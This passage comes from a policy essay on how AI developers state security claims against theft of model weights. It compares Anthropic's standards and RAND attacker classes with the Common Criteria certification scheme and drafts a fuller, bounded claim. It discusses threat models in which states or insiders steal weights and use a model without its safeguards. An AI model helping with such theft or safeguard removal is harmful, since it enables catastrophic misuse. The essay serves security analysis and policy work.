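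| States would gain little | Plausible for states with weapons programmes | Doubtful | Implausible |
| States would keep the copy | Uncertain, and the repair depends on it | Uncertain | Plausible |
| A government has accepted the risk | No public record | No public record | No public record, but the likeliest place for one |
| Other models add as much risk | Strongest, if open-weight models help novices as much | Requires tests of rivals' models without safeguards | Unavailable to the first developer to get there |

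Leaving out state-level attackers is usually defended on the grounds that a state would gain little from the model. That defence is inadequate at the novice threshold, because beginners gain a great deal and could get a copy from the state. Anthropic's recommendation for this threshold has a similar problem. It asks for an argument that isn't limited to particular thieves, so the argument would have to cover a small team that got its copy from a state, but the recommended precautions for the weights are only against opportunistic theft.

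Comparison with other models works best at this threshold, because novices may be able to download an open-weight model that helps them just as much. A developer that relies on this argument has to accept that its own filters also do little good, since novices can avoid them by using the open-weight model.

At the threshold for novel weapons, more of the risk comes from states themselves. Anthropic found that well-resourced teams could gain significantly from Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and many state programmes would count as such teams. A developer that limited its conclusion to non-state groups would therefore leave out much of the risk that the threshold is meant to cover.

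The situation for automated AI research is the reverse of the one at the novice threshold. A state would probably guard a stolen model that could design its own successors, so the copy would be less likely to spread. But a state whose AI companies are behind would gain more from the model than almost anyone else. The repair assumes both that a state would keep a stolen model from spreading and that it would gain little from it. Each assumption is at least somewhat plausible at some thresholds, but they don't both look strong at any threshold.

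Anthropic's recommendations for this last threshold also do not allow the exclusions in its 2025 standard. They cover users backed by top-tier states and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the company's chief executive. A government is more likely to get involved here than at the other thresholds, because the balance of power between countries is at stake. But a government that took the risk seriously enough to accept it formally would probably demand stronger security first.

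### How another industry states a bounded claim

Makers of smart cards, firewalls and operating systems have made bounded security claims since the 1990s under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The maker writes a document called a security target, which identifies the exact version of the product and lists the threats it should resist and the assumptions made, such as that only trusted staff can enter the server room. The maker has to show how the product or its surroundings deal with each threat. A licensed laboratory then examines the product, and a national authority issues the certificate.

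The laboratory also rates how strong an attacker the product can resist. It gives each possible attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. In the standard's general scoring table, an attack that takes four months gets 13 points for time, and one that takes more than six months gets 19. An attack that needs several kinds of expert gets another 8 points. A product earns the highest rating if the laboratory finds no practical attack that scores below 25.

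RAND's classes fit this scale only loosely, because the points describe an attack and the classes describe a whole operation. Still, a four-month attack by several kinds of expert, roughly what an OC3 team could manage, scores at least 21, so a product with the highest rating should resist it. A year-long attack by similar experts, which an OC4 team could mount, scores at least 27, more than the highest rating covers. Even the best Common Criteria rating therefore covers only limited attacks, but the limit is public.

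People can still overlook the limit. In 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate. The certificate's requirements assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that such a certificate meant little for a computer connected to the internet. The documents stated the limit, but most customers would have seen only the announcement.

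Buyers of a product with a Common Criteria certificate can judge for themselves whether the excluded attacks matter, because they know where the product will be used. But AI developers use their security claims to support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse, so they also have to say what the excluded attackers could do.

### One claim, rewritten

In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". That sentence doesn't say who most attackers are, when the claim was last true, or what happens if one of the others succeeds. A fuller version might read:

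> As of 1 December 2026, we believe that an operation with up to ten experienced people, several months and $1 million (RAND's OC3) would probably fail to steal the weights of any model we store. This assumes that the attackers use the best AI models on sale today. The claim doesn't cover employees who can get access to systems that process the weights, or operations against us by a state or a group with a state's resources. A state-level operation might succeed, and the thief could use the model without our safeguards or pass it to people those safeguards should stop. We have not shown that this risk is small, and our conclusion that catastrophic misuse is unlikely leaves it out. No government has agreed to take responsibility for the risk, so it falls on anyone a stolen copy might harm. We will review this claim every six months, and immediately if testers find a way to the weights, we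 detect an intruder near them, we train a model that crosses a higher threshold, or attackers get much better AI.

The details are only an illustration. Anthropic has not made this claim, and if its security is below SL3, as Brianna Rosen has said, it might not be able to. The 2025 policy already gave some of this information, including which attackers it excluded and a reason for excluding them. The illustration adds the date, the harm an excluded thief could do, who bears that risk, and an admission that the conclusion about misuse doesn't count that risk. The admission makes the gap explicit, as an undeveloped claim.

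The review conditions are defeaters that the developer has named in advance. Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend updating safety cases at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. A developer can fix a jailbreak but can't undo a theft, so early warning matters more for theft. Three of the four conditions for an immediate review could apply before anyone reaches the weights. The fourth, an intruder near the weights, might come too late to prevent a theft.

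Publishing the rewritten claim should give attackers little help, because it doesn't describe any particular defence, and a state already knows whether it has more than ten hackers and $1 million. Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle to publishing it. A company that publicly admits it hasn't shown a risk to be small will look worse than a competitor that just calls itself highly secure, even if their defences are identical. Few companies are likely to volunteer the longer version unless customers or regulators ask all of them for the same details.
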